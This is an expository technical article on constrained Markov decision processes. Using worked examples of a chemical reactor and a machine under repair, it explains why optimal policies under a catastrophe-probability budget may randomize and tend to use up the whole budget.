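# Randomized optimal policies and constraint saturation in constrained Markov decision processes

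## What a constrained Markov decision process is, and how a catastrophe becomes a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions with random outcomes, in which the goal is to maximize a reward while keeping one or more expected costs within limits. It adds the cost limits to the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of such decisions. Engineers have used CMDPs to plan machine maintenance, manage communication networks and, more recently, train robots. With the limits, the best plan may have to choose between actions at random, and it uses up the whole permitted cost whenever allowing more would increase the reward. Both facts matter for safety when the permitted cost is a probability of catastrophe rather than, say, a delay on a telephone line.

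### The parts of the model

Suppose an operator manages a chemical reactor. Each morning the reactor is in one of three *states*: normal, hot or exploded. The operator picks an *action*, to run the reactor or cool it. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each state the next morning. They depend only on today's state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. In this example, a day of running turns a normal reactor hot half the time. A hot reactor that runs for a day explodes with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise stays hot. A day of cooling always returns a hot reactor to normal.

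Each day of running earns a *reward* of one batch of product, and a day of cooling earns nothing. The model also records a *cost*, separately from the reward, which here is 1 on the day of an explosion and 0 on every other day. The *horizon* is the period over which rewards and costs count. The season has a 1 in 100 chance of ending each evening, so it lasts 100 days on average unless an explosion cuts it short. One season is a *run*.

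A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *deterministic* policy assigns one action to each state, such as "run when normal, cool when hot". A *randomized* policy chooses its action at random, with fixed probabilities, in at least one state, such as "when hot, run with probability one quarter". Both kinds are *stationary* if they depend only on the current state. A *history-dependent* policy may also depend on the past, such as the number of days since the last cooling.

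Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π from a given starting state, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The CMDP problem is then:

maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the *budget*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the general form, with several costs and a separate limit on each, and call the policies that respect every limit the feasible set. If the reactor starts out normal, the cautious policy of cooling whenever it is hot produces an average of 66.9 batches a season and never causes an explosion. Running every day produces an average of 91.2 batches, but 8.9% of seasons end in an explosion. An owner who sets d at 0.01 rules out running every day but doesn't specify which policy the operator should use instead.

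### Catastrophe as a cost of one

The reactor's cost function follows a construction by Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They mark certain states as error states, where control ends. From an error state the process moves to an *absorbing* state, which it never leaves, and that move has a cost of 1. All other costs are zero, so the total cost of a run is 1 if the run contains a catastrophe and 0 if it does not. If the catastrophe has probability p, the expected total cost is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. A limit of 0.01 on expected cost is therefore exactly a limit of 1% on the probability of catastrophe, and all known results about CMDPs apply to it.

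Geibel and Wysotzki give two reasons for not simply attaching a large negative reward to the explosion. A penalty steers the policy away from error states but leaves the size of the remaining risk unknown. And where an explosion could kill people, it seems wrong to them to combine that loss with the plant's yield in a single reward. They state that their aim is to maximize the policy's value while keeping its risk under the threshold, rather than to minimize the risk.

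The expected cost equals the probability of a catastrophe only without *discounting*. Many CMDPs have no natural end, and researchers keep the totals finite by multiplying a reward or cost that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ at 0.99, an explosion 100 days away adds 0.37 to the total instead of 1. As Geibel and Wysotzki point out, the discounted risk can never exceed the true risk, and it gives more weight to errors in the near future.

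With discounting, the expected cost is still a probability, but now of the catastrophe happening before a random deadline that is 1/(1 − γ) steps away on average. This is because multiplying by γᵗ has the same effect on the average as ending the run at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this equivalence to move between endless and finite runs. The reactor's season ends this way, so 8.9% is also the discounted risk, at γ = 0.99, of a reactor that runs every day forever. That reactor's true risk is 100%, because it will eventually explode, after about a thousand days on average. A discounted budget therefore limits the risk of a catastrophe in the near term but can allow almost any risk of a distant one.

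### Limits on the average, on the probability and on every run

A limit on expected cost constrains the average over many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this standard limit and states that the limit does not guarantee that each individual run stays within the budget. A stricter designer might limit the probability of a bad run or require every run to stay within bounds.

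*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares a limit on average damage with a limit on damage in every run, using a problem with two actions. The agent may go left any number of times, each time earning one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage. Going right ends the run. If average damage may not exceed 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is exactly 5, but one run in six does no damage, one in three does more than 5 units, and more than one in eight does over 10. If no run may exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, which does exactly 5 units of damage every time but requires memory to count the moves.

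The counting policy also satisfies the limit on average damage and earns the same expected reward of 5, so the example is slightly weaker evidence against that limit than it looks. The limit allows damage to vary between runs but does not require it. *SteinGate* (2026), a method for training policies that pays special attention to the worst outcomes, starts from the problem that a policy can satisfy such a limit despite rare catastrophic failures if enough other runs are safe.

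A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad event but not its size. Suppose at most 10% of runs in the left-right problem may do more than 5 units of damage. At the start of each run, a policy could choose at random to go left a million times with probability 10%, and five times otherwise. It would satisfy the chance constraint, yet its average damage would exceed 100,000 units. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) treat limits on accumulated cost and limits on the probability of failure as distinct problems. They train a humanoid robot and a small drone with a method that can accept either kind of limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also matches different notions of safety with different tools. It reserves barrier functions and shields, which block unsafe actions, for systems that must never leave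 a safe set.

If a catastrophe always costs 1 and can happen only once because it leads to an absorbing state, a limit on its expected cost is also a limit on its probability. If a robot could instead enter a danger zone, leave and return, the expected number of visits would include each return and could far exceed the probability of entering at all. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a limit on expected visits is therefore a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe (a joint chance constraint, in control engineering).

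A limit on every run is stricter. With a budget below 1, it allows no catastrophe at all, so only the cautious policy is allowed for the reactor. Wachi and colleagues observe that such strictness usually reduces reward, and Geibel and Wysotzki note that in general no policy can avoid error states entirely. These are the usual reasons for setting a budget above zero.

### Why a need for chance is surprising

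In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Suppose an optimal policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions in some state. The value of the toss is a weighted average of the two actions' values, which cannot exceed the larger one, so always taking the better action does at least as well. For the reactor without a limit, the deterministic policy of running every day is best.

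This argument can fail under a budget, because always taking the better action may exceed the budget. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. A run that starts on the right earns 1 on both a main score and a second score, and the average of the second score must not fall below zero. A run that starts on the left earns nothing on either score if it stays, but earns 1 on the main score and −1 on the second if it moves right. Suppose that three quarters of runs start on the left. Always moving brings the average second score to −0.5, which breaks the limit. Never moving is the only deterministic policy within the limit, and it averages 0.25 on the main score. Moving with probability one third brings the average second score to exactly zero and doubles the average main score to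 0.5.

The example also shows why the definition of a CMDP must specify where runs start. If every run begins on the left, the limit rules out moving, and the best policy is different. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, has one policy that is best from every starting state. The example also shows that a single constraint can make randomization necessary, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomized policies with multiple constraints.

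The same post acknowledges that randomizing has practical drawbacks. A company may find it hard to explain why it chose at random what a customer saw, and self-driving cars raise similar questions of accountability. Requiring deterministic policies has a computational drawback. The post proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a classic hard problem in computing.

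The effect of a limit depends on when it applies. *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems* considers a machine whose average hazard over the rest of its working cycle must stay under a bound each time the operator decides to keep it. The optimal policy there is unique and deterministic. A standard CMDP limits expected cost only as measured from the start, so a policy can accept more danger in some situations in exchange for less in others.

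*Slack* is the part of the budget that a policy leaves unused, d − C(π). *Saturation* means that there is no slack, so the constraint holds with equality and is called binding. Suppose the reactor's owner allows a 1% chance of explosion and the operator runs the reactor on 10% of the mornings when it is hot. The chance of an explosion is then about 0.35%, the slack is 0.65 percentage points, and the season yields 67.9 batches. Running it on 25.4% of hot mornings removes the slack and raises the yield to 69.6 batches. A budget of 10% would not bind, because the chance of an explosion stays below 10% even if the operator runs the reactor every day.

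Budgets of this kind are as old as the field. Derman (1963), in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, asked how to make equipment last as long as possible between replacements while bounding the probability that it ends its service in certain undesirable states. Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, bounded the probability of a failure in service and found that, for equipment that ages, the best rule is a wear threshold with some randomization. He computed it by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under limits. Lodewijk Kallenberg's 1983 monograph used the same method to treat finite Markov decision problems systematically, and in 1985 Frederick Beutler and Keith Ross showed that under one limit on long-run average cost an optimal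 policy needs to randomize in at most one state. Much of the later demand for the theory came from queues and communication networks. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) applied it to priorities among several queues, and Eitan Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, each with its own bounds on delay and loss. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave the theory the form that researchers on safe machine learning now cite.

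A network operator who promises to lose at most one packet in a thousand has no reason to regret losing exactly that many, because the promise describes acceptable service and idle capacity is waste. The reactor's owner may instead have meant 1% as a ceiling that good operation would stay well below. A CMDP cannot express that difference. It treats the allowed probability of catastrophe as a budget, and the best policy under a 1% limit uses the full 1% to gain fewer than three extra batches a season.

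## A single decision whose best policy is a coin toss

The reactor's operator makes a decision every morning, but a budget can make randomization optimal even when there is only one decision. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action earns 1 and carries no risk of catastrophe. The risky action earns 10 on average and causes a catastrophe with probability 4%. (The average already accounts for any reward lost in a catastrophe.) The budget allows at most a 1% probability of catastrophe.

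Taking the risky action with certainty breaks the limit, so the best deterministic policy is to take the safe action, which earns 1 and has no chance of catastrophe. A randomized policy takes the risky action with some probability q. Its expected reward is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 = 1 + 9q, and its probability of catastrophe is 0.04q. Reward rises with q, so the best q is the largest one within the limit. Setting 0.04q = 0.01 gives q = 0.25. The agent could toss two fair coins and take the risky action only if both land heads. This policy earns 3.25 on average, more than three times as much as the best deterministic policy, and its probability of catastrophe is exactly the 1% allowed.

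The agent's risk is 1% only before the toss. After the toss, the agent has a three in four chance of facing no risk and a one in four chance of facing a 4% risk, which is four times the limit.

### How the best policy changes with the budget

| Budget | Chance of taking the risky action | Expected reward | Budget left unspent | Reward of the best deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
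| 0.5% | 0.125 | 2.125 | 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0% | 1 |
| 3.9% | 0.975 | 9.775 | 0% | 1 |
| 4% | 1 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | 10 | 1% | 10 |

Up to a budget of 4%, each extra percentage point raises the expected reward by 2.25, and the best policy uses the whole budget. (The next section proves that this happens whenever a larger budget would allow a higher expected reward.) At 4% the agent takes the risky action every time, and any further budget goes unused. The best deterministic policy earns 1 at every budget below 4% and jumps to 10 at 4%, because its risk can only be 0% or 4%. Larger problems have such jumps too. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes a simulated navigation task in which mixing two routes had an average cost of 25.49, against 29.35 for the best single policy within the risk limit.

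The slope of 2.25 per percentage point, or 225 per unit of probability, is the *multiplier*, and it is also the penalty at which the two actions tie. If a catastrophe subtracts 225 units of reward, the risky action is worth 10 − 0.04 × 225 = 1, the same as the safe one. The agent should always take the risk if the penalty is smaller than this and never if it is larger. No penalty makes q = 0.25 the only best choice, because at exactly 225 every value of q is equally good, including q = 1, which carries four times the permitted risk.

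*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) draws the same lesson from another one-decision problem. One action keeps the system safe and earns nothing, and the other earns a reward but leads to failure one step later. With a discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the best policy takes the failing action with probability 0.1. Its discounted risk is then exactly at the limit, although the actual probability of failure is 10%. The penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes every other policy optimal. The paper concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

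### The problem as a linear program

With many states and steps, the probabilities of a policy's choices no longer enter its reward and cost in such a simple way. The chance of taking a risk on day 10, for example, depends on the choices that brought the system to that day's state. The standard remedy is to describe a policy by its *occupation measure* x. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with discounting:

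x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t).

In the reactor's season, x(hot, run) is the expected number of days on which the operator runs a hot reactor. Multiplying x by 1 − γ turns these counts into shares of time. If r(s, a) is the reward for one step, the expected total reward is the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a) over all states and actions. Every expected cost is a similar sum. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum note in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (2008) that two policies with the same occupation measure x therefore earn the same expected total reward under every reward function, so an optimizer can search for the best x instead of the best policy.

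Write μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s, and p(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. A discounted CMDP with K cost limits is then the following problem:

maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), subject to

- Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,
- Σ cₖ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ dₖ for each limit k = 1, …, K,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

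The balance equations in the first line require the expected number of visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals. Any x that satisfies them and has no negative entries is the occupation measure of some policy. A stationary policy with occupation measure x takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b. Policies that remember the past produce no other occupation measures, so memory cannot increase the best expected reward in a discounted CMDP.

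Everything in the problem is linear in x, so it is a linear program. In *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, Borkar credits Manne with this approach for finite problems. He adds that it can handle limits on secondary costs where dynamic programming, the usual method for MDPs, is awkward or infeasible.

For the single decision, the balance equation is x(safe) + x(risky) = 1. The possible points form a line segment whose two ends are the two deterministic policies. The limit 0.04 x(risky) ≤ 0.01 cuts off the risky end, so the segment now ends at x(risky) = 0.25.

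With more states and actions, the balance equations and the requirement that no entry be negative define a *polytope*, a flat-sided solid that may have many dimensions. Its *corners* are the points that do not lie between two other points of the solid. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may also attain it.

Without cost limits, every corner is the occupation measure of a deterministic policy. Suppose a policy π randomizes between actions a and b in some state it visits. The policy πₐ always takes a in that state, π_b always takes b there, and both match π everywhere else. Denardo and colleagues show that the occupation measure of π is a weighted average of those of πₐ and π_b, with positive weights. It therefore lies between two other points and is not a corner. Conversely, the occupation measure of a deterministic policy is always a corner. Suppose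 it were a weighted average of two others. Because entries cannot be negative, neither of the two could put weight on an action the policy never takes. Both would then come from policies that match the deterministic one in every state they reach, so the two would be the same point.

The weight on πₐ is the number of times π takes a in that state, divided by the number of times πₐ does. In the reactor example, the best stationary policy under a 1% limit runs the reactor on 25.4% of hot mornings, or 10 hot days in an average season. Running every day would give 89.2 such days, because a hot reactor that keeps running stays hot, so the weight on that policy is 10/89.2, or 11.2%. The operator could instead toss once at the start of the season and, with probability 11.2%, run every day that season, or otherwise cool the reactor whenever it is hot. This gives the same average of 69.6 batches and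 the same 1% chance of an explosion overall, but 88.8% of seasons carry no risk and the rest carry 8.9%. Denardo and colleagues likewise caution that a mixture of deterministic policies can match a policy's expected totals without matching its probabilities for whole runs.

A cost limit makes a flat cut through the polytope. The cut removes every point over the limit and creates a new corner wherever it crosses an edge. Each edge joins two deterministic policies, so each new corner is a mixture of the two, like the operator's coin toss at the start of the season.

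### How much randomization the limits can require

Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, measure randomization by counting actions. A deterministic policy for a problem with n states uses n actions, one in each state. They prove that if at least one policy satisfies all K limits, some optimal stationary policy uses at most n + K actions. With K = 2, that policy might toss a coin in two states or choose randomly among three actions in one state. Other optimal policies may randomize more.

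For finitely many states and actions, counting equations proves the theorem. Let x be a reward-maximizing corner of the set of points that satisfy all the conditions, including the cost limits. Let n now be the number of states that x visits, B the number of limits that bind at x, and P the number of positive entries of x. The claim is that P is at most n + B.

Suppose instead that P is larger than n + B. We want a nonzero change v to the positive entries of x that preserves the balance equation in each visited state and the total cost under each binding limit. These requirements are n + B linear equations in P unknowns, with zero on the right-hand side. Such a system always has a nonzero solution when there are more unknowns than equations, so v exists. It also preserves the balance equations of unvisited states, because no action with a positive entry in x leads to them.

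For that change v and any small enough ε > 0, both x + εv and x − εv satisfy the balance equations and the binding limits, their positive entries stay positive, and the limits with slack still hold. But x lies halfway between these two points, which contradicts the choice of x as a corner. So P is at most n + B. Each visited state uses at least one action, which leaves at most B extra actions, and any single action can be assigned in an unvisited state. Since B cannot exceed K, this proves the theorem.

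The proof gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem, because only binding limits count. Each limit that the optimal policy leaves slack lowers the bound by one. A binding limit also adds nothing to the count if its equation follows from those of other binding limits, as happens when its total cost is always the sum of the totals under two others. The bound therefore depends on the *rank* of the binding limits, which is how many of them are linearly independent.

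Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, prove a refinement of this kind for long-run averages, counting deterministic policies rather than actions. If the binding limits have rank r, an optimal policy can choose at random, once at the start, from at most r + 1 deterministic policies. In their problem, a scheduler decides which of K sensors may transmit in each time slot. Each sensor has a limit on how often it transmits, and another limit applies to their combined frequency. Only one sensor can transmit at a time, so the combined frequency is the sum of the individual ones. The K + 1 limits therefore have rank at most K, and the scheduler needs at most K + 1 deterministic policies instead of K + 2. In a numerical example with two sensors, the combined limit of 0.5 fell strictly between two transmission frequencies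 that deterministic policies could reach at the optimum, so the best scheduler had to randomize.

For discounted problems, Denardo and colleagues also show that the optimal mixture can consist of at most K + 1 deterministic policies in a sequence where each differs from the next in only one state. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs at most two policies, which differ in one state, just as the operator's two policies differ only in what to do with a hot reactor.

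The earliest of these general bounds concerned long-run averages. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved that some optimal stationary policy has a degree of randomization of at most K, so it randomizes in at most K states. He assumed that there are finitely many states and actions, and that under any deterministic policy the system eventually settles into one set of states, wherever it starts. Borkar (1994), in *Ergodic control of Markov Chains with Constraints*, extended the result to countably many states under very general conditions. Feinberg and Shwartz's theorem for discounted rewards also covers countably many states.

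Ross's assumption about where the system settles matters when a change, such as a catastrophe, cannot be undone. Suppose a machine starts in mode A, where it earns nothing and costs nothing. At any step it can switch to mode B, where it stays forever and both earns 1 and costs 1 per step. The long-run average cost may not exceed one half. A stationary policy that switches with any positive probability eventually ends up in B, at an average cost of 1. The only stationary policy within the limit is never to switch, which earns nothing. But a fair coin toss at the start, between switching at once and never switching, has an expected average reward of one half and an expected average cost exactly at the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) allows the agent to draw one deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it forever. With one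 limit, the agent needs to choose between at most two such policies.

Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, treat undiscounted totals, such as the true probability of catastrophe. They minimize one nonnegative cost under limits on K others, and assume that no policy is optimal if it takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the "cemetery", the absorbing state. Under mild further conditions, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is again optimal. An agent with a single limit on the probability of catastrophe therefore needs at most one coin toss between two deterministic policies, however many states there are.

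### When a deterministic policy is enough

The bound is an upper limit, and often the best policy needs no coin toss. If every budget is slack, then B = 0 and some optimal policy is deterministic, as in the one-decision example with a budget of 5% and the reactor with a budget of 10%.

The best policy under a binding budget can also be a corner that was there before the cut, and therefore deterministic, as it is at 4% in the one-decision example. But a deterministic policy that uses exactly the whole budget isn't always the best one. Suppose the agent gains a third action that earns 2 with a 1% risk. At a budget of 1%, this action uses the whole budget, but a toss between the original two actions still earns more, 3.25 on average. If the new action earned 5 instead, it would beat that toss, and the best policy at 1% would be deterministic. At a budget of 2%, the agent would need to randomize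 again, taking the risky action with probability one third and the new action otherwise, for an average of 6.67.

Memory can sometimes replace the coin. Ross shows that with one limit on a long-run average, a *round-robin* policy, which rotates between choices without randomizing, is also optimal. If the agent faced the one-decision problem every day, and the limit applied to its average risk per day, it could take the risky action every fourth day. In the left-right problem, counting the moves replaced the coin. Chance in the environment can also replace it. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) covers models in which no single state has positive probability. In these models, the corners are deterministic even with cost limits.

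A budget of zero never requires randomization if costs cannot be negative. The limit then requires the sum of c(s, a) x(s, a) to be at most 0. No term is negative, so every term must be zero, and x(s, a) = 0 wherever c(s, a) is positive. The limit therefore only forbids the actions that have a positive cost. Let x be a corner of the remaining set with the highest reward. If x lay halfway between two other points of the original polytope, both points would also avoid every costly action, because two nonnegative numbers average to zero only if both are zero. Both points would then belong to the remaining set, and x would not be one of its corners. So x is a corner of the original polytope, and every such corner is a deterministic policy.

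The same argument works for several zero budgets at once. If a problem combines them with ordinary budgets, only the ordinary ones can add to the number of extra actions. The argument requires that costs cannot be negative, so that a run without a catastrophe cannot cancel out a run with one. The blog post's example with two scores had a limit of zero and still needed a coin toss, because a gain on one run could make up for a loss on another.

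Finding the permitted actions can take several rounds. An action with no immediate risk may lead to a state where every action is risky. The designer must then forbid that action too and check whether any other state has no safe action left. For systems with deterministic dynamics, Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever the *viability kernel*. Within it, the zero-risk problem becomes an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

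A zero budget also avoids two difficulties that come with positive ones. First, the discounted risk is zero only if the true risk is zero, so a policy that meets the budget has no risk of even a distant catastrophe. Second, a penalty can replace the constraint. Massiani and colleagues prove that if failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable, some finite penalty makes the optimal policies both safe and best among the safe ones, and any larger penalty does too. In the one-decision example, any penalty above 225 makes the agent always choose the safe action. With a budget of 0.01% instead of zero, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 1/400, and no penalty makes that policy the only optimal one.

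## A machine run for the long term: why the whole budget is spent

Under a positive budget, the right penalty identifies which policies to mix, although no penalty can single out the best policy itself. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, built a solution method on this fact for systems that run indefinitely under a limit on long-run average cost. They were thinking of computers and communication networks, which handle so many jobs in a short time that discounting hardly matters. The limit might cap how often such a system crashes. Their argument also explains why the best policy uses the whole budget.

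Consider a machine that is either up or under repair. In each step that it is up, an operator runs it slowly or fast. Slow running earns 1 and never causes a failure. Fast running earns 2, but with probability 0.2 the machine fails and spends the next step under repair, earning nothing. Each step of repair has a cost of 1, so the average cost is the share of time that the machine is down, which may be at most 10%.

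If the operator always runs the machine slowly, it earns 1 per step and is never down. If the operator always runs it fast, it fails once every five steps of running on average. One step in six then goes to repair, so downtime is 16.7% and the average reward is 10/6, or 1.67. Of these two policies, only always running slowly keeps downtime within the 10% limit. Now suppose the operator runs the machine fast with probability q whenever it is up. Each step of running leads to 0.2q steps of repair on average, so downtime is 0.2q/(1 + 0.2q) and the average reward is (1 + q)/(1 + 0.2q). Downtime reaches the limit at q = 5/9, where the average reward is 1.4.

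### A price on downtime

Let R(π) and C(π) now stand for the long-run average reward and cost per step. Beutler and Ross subtract a multiplier λ times the cost from the reward at every step. For any fixed λ, the result is an ordinary MDP with no cost limit, so some deterministic policy achieves the highest score R(π) − λC(π). In the machine example, "always slow" scores 1 at every λ and "always fast" scores 5/3 − λ/6. The two tie at λ = 4, with "always fast" scoring higher below that value and "always slow" above it.

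A higher λ never raises the cost of the best policy. To see this, let π₁ have the highest score at λ and π₂ the highest score at some larger λ′. Then:

R(π₁) − λC(π₁) ≥ R(π₂) − λC(π₂), and

R(π₂) − λ′C(π₂) ≥ R(π₁) − λ′C(π₁).

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(C(π₁) − C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂ costs no more than π₁. The first inequality then shows that π₂ earns no more either.

The *critical* λ is the point where the cost of the best policy falls to the limit or below it. If the cost equals the limit at some λ, the deterministic policy that is best there also solves the constrained problem. Otherwise the cost jumps past the limit, as the machine's downtime jumps from 16.7% to zero at λ = 4. Beutler and Ross show that two deterministic policies then tie at the critical λ, one with a cost above the limit and one below it. They toss a biased coin at every step to choose between the two. The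 average cost changes continuously with the coin's bias, so some bias makes the cost equal the limit.

The mixture must also still have the highest score at the critical λ. Beutler and Ross check this with the *dynamic programming equation*:

J + h(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

Here J is the highest average score, and h(s) is how much better or worse it is to be in state s than in a reference state. For the machine at λ = 4, J is 1. With "up" as the reference state, h is −5 for repair, because a step of repair scores −4, which is 5 below the average. Slow running is therefore worth 1, and fast running is worth 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Both actions attain the maximum, so any random choice between them does too, and every value of q gives an average score of 1, including the 5/9 that meets the limit.

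*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares such a tie to rock-paper-scissors. If one player picks each move with probability one third, all of the other player's strategies do equally well, but any strategy other than equal probabilities can be exploited. In the constrained problem, the opponent would choose λ to minimize R(π) − λ[C(π) − d]. If the operator runs the machine fast q = 5/9 of the time, the opponent can't gain by changing λ. If the operator runs it fast more often than that, the opponent can gain by raising λ above 4, and if less often, by lowering λ below 4.

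### What the method assumes

Beutler and Ross assume that there are finitely many states and that under every deterministic policy the system can reach one particular state from all the others. For the machine, that state is "up". They also assume that every policy that is optimal without the limit breaks it, and that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. The last assumption keeps the critical λ finite, because a large enough λ penalizes cost so heavily that this policy scores better than any policy that breaks the limit.

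Because one state is always reachable, the long-run averages do not depend on where the system starts. An optimal policy therefore stays optimal whichever state the system reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, examine an example by Haviv in which this fails. Half of all runs enter a branch they never leave, earning nothing and spending 20% of their time in bad states. The other half reach a choice between earning $10 and $20 a step, and the $20 option means spending 10% of the time in bad states. The limit on time in bad states, averaged over all runs from the start, is 12.5%. The $20 option would bring that average to 15%, so the policy has to take the $10. But an operator who started at the choice could take the $20, since 10% is within the limit.

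Haviv objected that the best decision should not depend on a branch the run has already avoided. Chong and colleagues replied that the policy is still optimal when the choice is made, but for a tighter limit of 5%, because the possibility of the bad branch has already used up the other 7.5 percentage points. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* treats problems with such separate branches in general, where an optimal policy may have to change over time as well as randomize.

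### Why every optimal policy uses the whole budget

Let π* be the policy that Beutler and Ross construct, with a cost of exactly d. No policy π has a higher score at the critical λ, so R(π*) − λd ≥ R(π) − λC(π). Rearranging gives their key inequality:

R(π*) ≥ R(π) + λ[d − C(π)].

The bracket is the slack of π. If π is within the limit, its slack is zero or more, so π earns no more than π*. This proves that π* is optimal.

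Suppose now that π is also optimal. Then R(π) = R(π*), and the inequality reduces to λ[d − C(π)] ≤ 0. If λ is positive, then C(π) ≥ d. Since π is within the limit, C(π) ≤ d as well, so C(π) = d. Thus, when λ is positive, every optimal policy saturates the constraint, including policies with memory.

The inequality also implies that a policy with slack e earns at least λe less per step than the optimum. With λ = 4, an operator who keeps the machine's downtime at 8% instead of the allowed 10% gives up at least 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 per step.

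With several limits, each has its own multiplier. Chong and colleagues' optimality conditions require each multiplier times the slack in its limit to be zero. An optimal policy therefore uses up every budget that has a positive multiplier.

Another proof uses no multiplier and also covers single decisions, discounted totals and the probability of catastrophe in a finite run. Suppose a policy π leaves slack, although a larger budget would allow some policy π⁺ with a higher reward. A mixed policy chooses at random at the start, following π⁺ with a small probability ε and π otherwise. This changes the expected cost by ε[C(π⁺) − C(π)], which fits within the slack if ε is small enough. The expected reward rises by ε[R(π⁺) − R(π)], so π was not optimal.

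This proof relies on randomization. A designer who allows only deterministic policies cannot mix in a small share of a riskier one, so the best deterministic policy for the single decision used none of its 1% budget.

### What an extra unit of budget is worth

Write V(d) for the highest reward possible with budget d. Applying the key inequality to the best policy for some other budget d′ gives:

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d).

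A small increase in the budget therefore raises the reward by at most λ times the increase, and cutting the budget lowers the reward by at least λ times the cut. In the machine example, V(d) = 1 + 4d for budgets up to 16.7%, so each extra percentage point of permitted downtime in that range adds 0.04 to the reward per step.

On a graph of V, the inequality describes a line of slope λ that touches the curve at d and never passes below it. V is therefore *concave*, so each additional unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. Mixing policies also shows this. Choosing between the best policies for two budgets with a fair coin toss earns, in expectation, the average of their rewards and stays within the average of their budgets, so the best policy for that average budget must do at least as well.

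With only two speeds, the value of extra budget stays constant until it drops to zero. Suppose the machine also has a medium speed that earns 1.6 and causes a failure with probability 0.05. Always running at medium speed earns 1.52 with 4.8% downtime. For budgets below 4.8%, the best policy mixes slow and medium running, and λ is 11. For budgets between 4.8% and 16.7%, it mixes medium and fast running, and λ is only 1.2. The first few points of downtime are best used on medium speed, which gains more reward per failure than fast speed. With all three speeds available, the machine earns 1.59 at a budget of 10%.

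To find the critical λ, a planner can try different values and solve an ordinary MDP for each. Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, do this for a transmitter that sends updates from several sources to a remote controller. Some errors matter more than others; for example, wrongly reporting that a vehicle is on course is more dangerous than misreporting its normal status. The constraint limits how often the transmitter may send. They show that, with finitely many actions, the best policy's transmission frequency falls in steps as λ rises and is flat between steps. The common method of repeatedly halving an interval of λ can therefore take many rounds.

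Luo and Pappas instead move directly to the λ at which two candidate policies tie. For the machine with three speeds, "always slow" and "always fast" tie at 4. At that price, "always medium" scores 1.33 while the other two score 1. Its downtime is within the limit, so it replaces "always slow" as the candidate on that side. "Always medium" and "always fast" tie at 1.2, where no other policy scores higher, and the search ends. (Learning algorithms usually adjust λ gradually instead.)

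### When the limit is slack, impossible or as low as it can be

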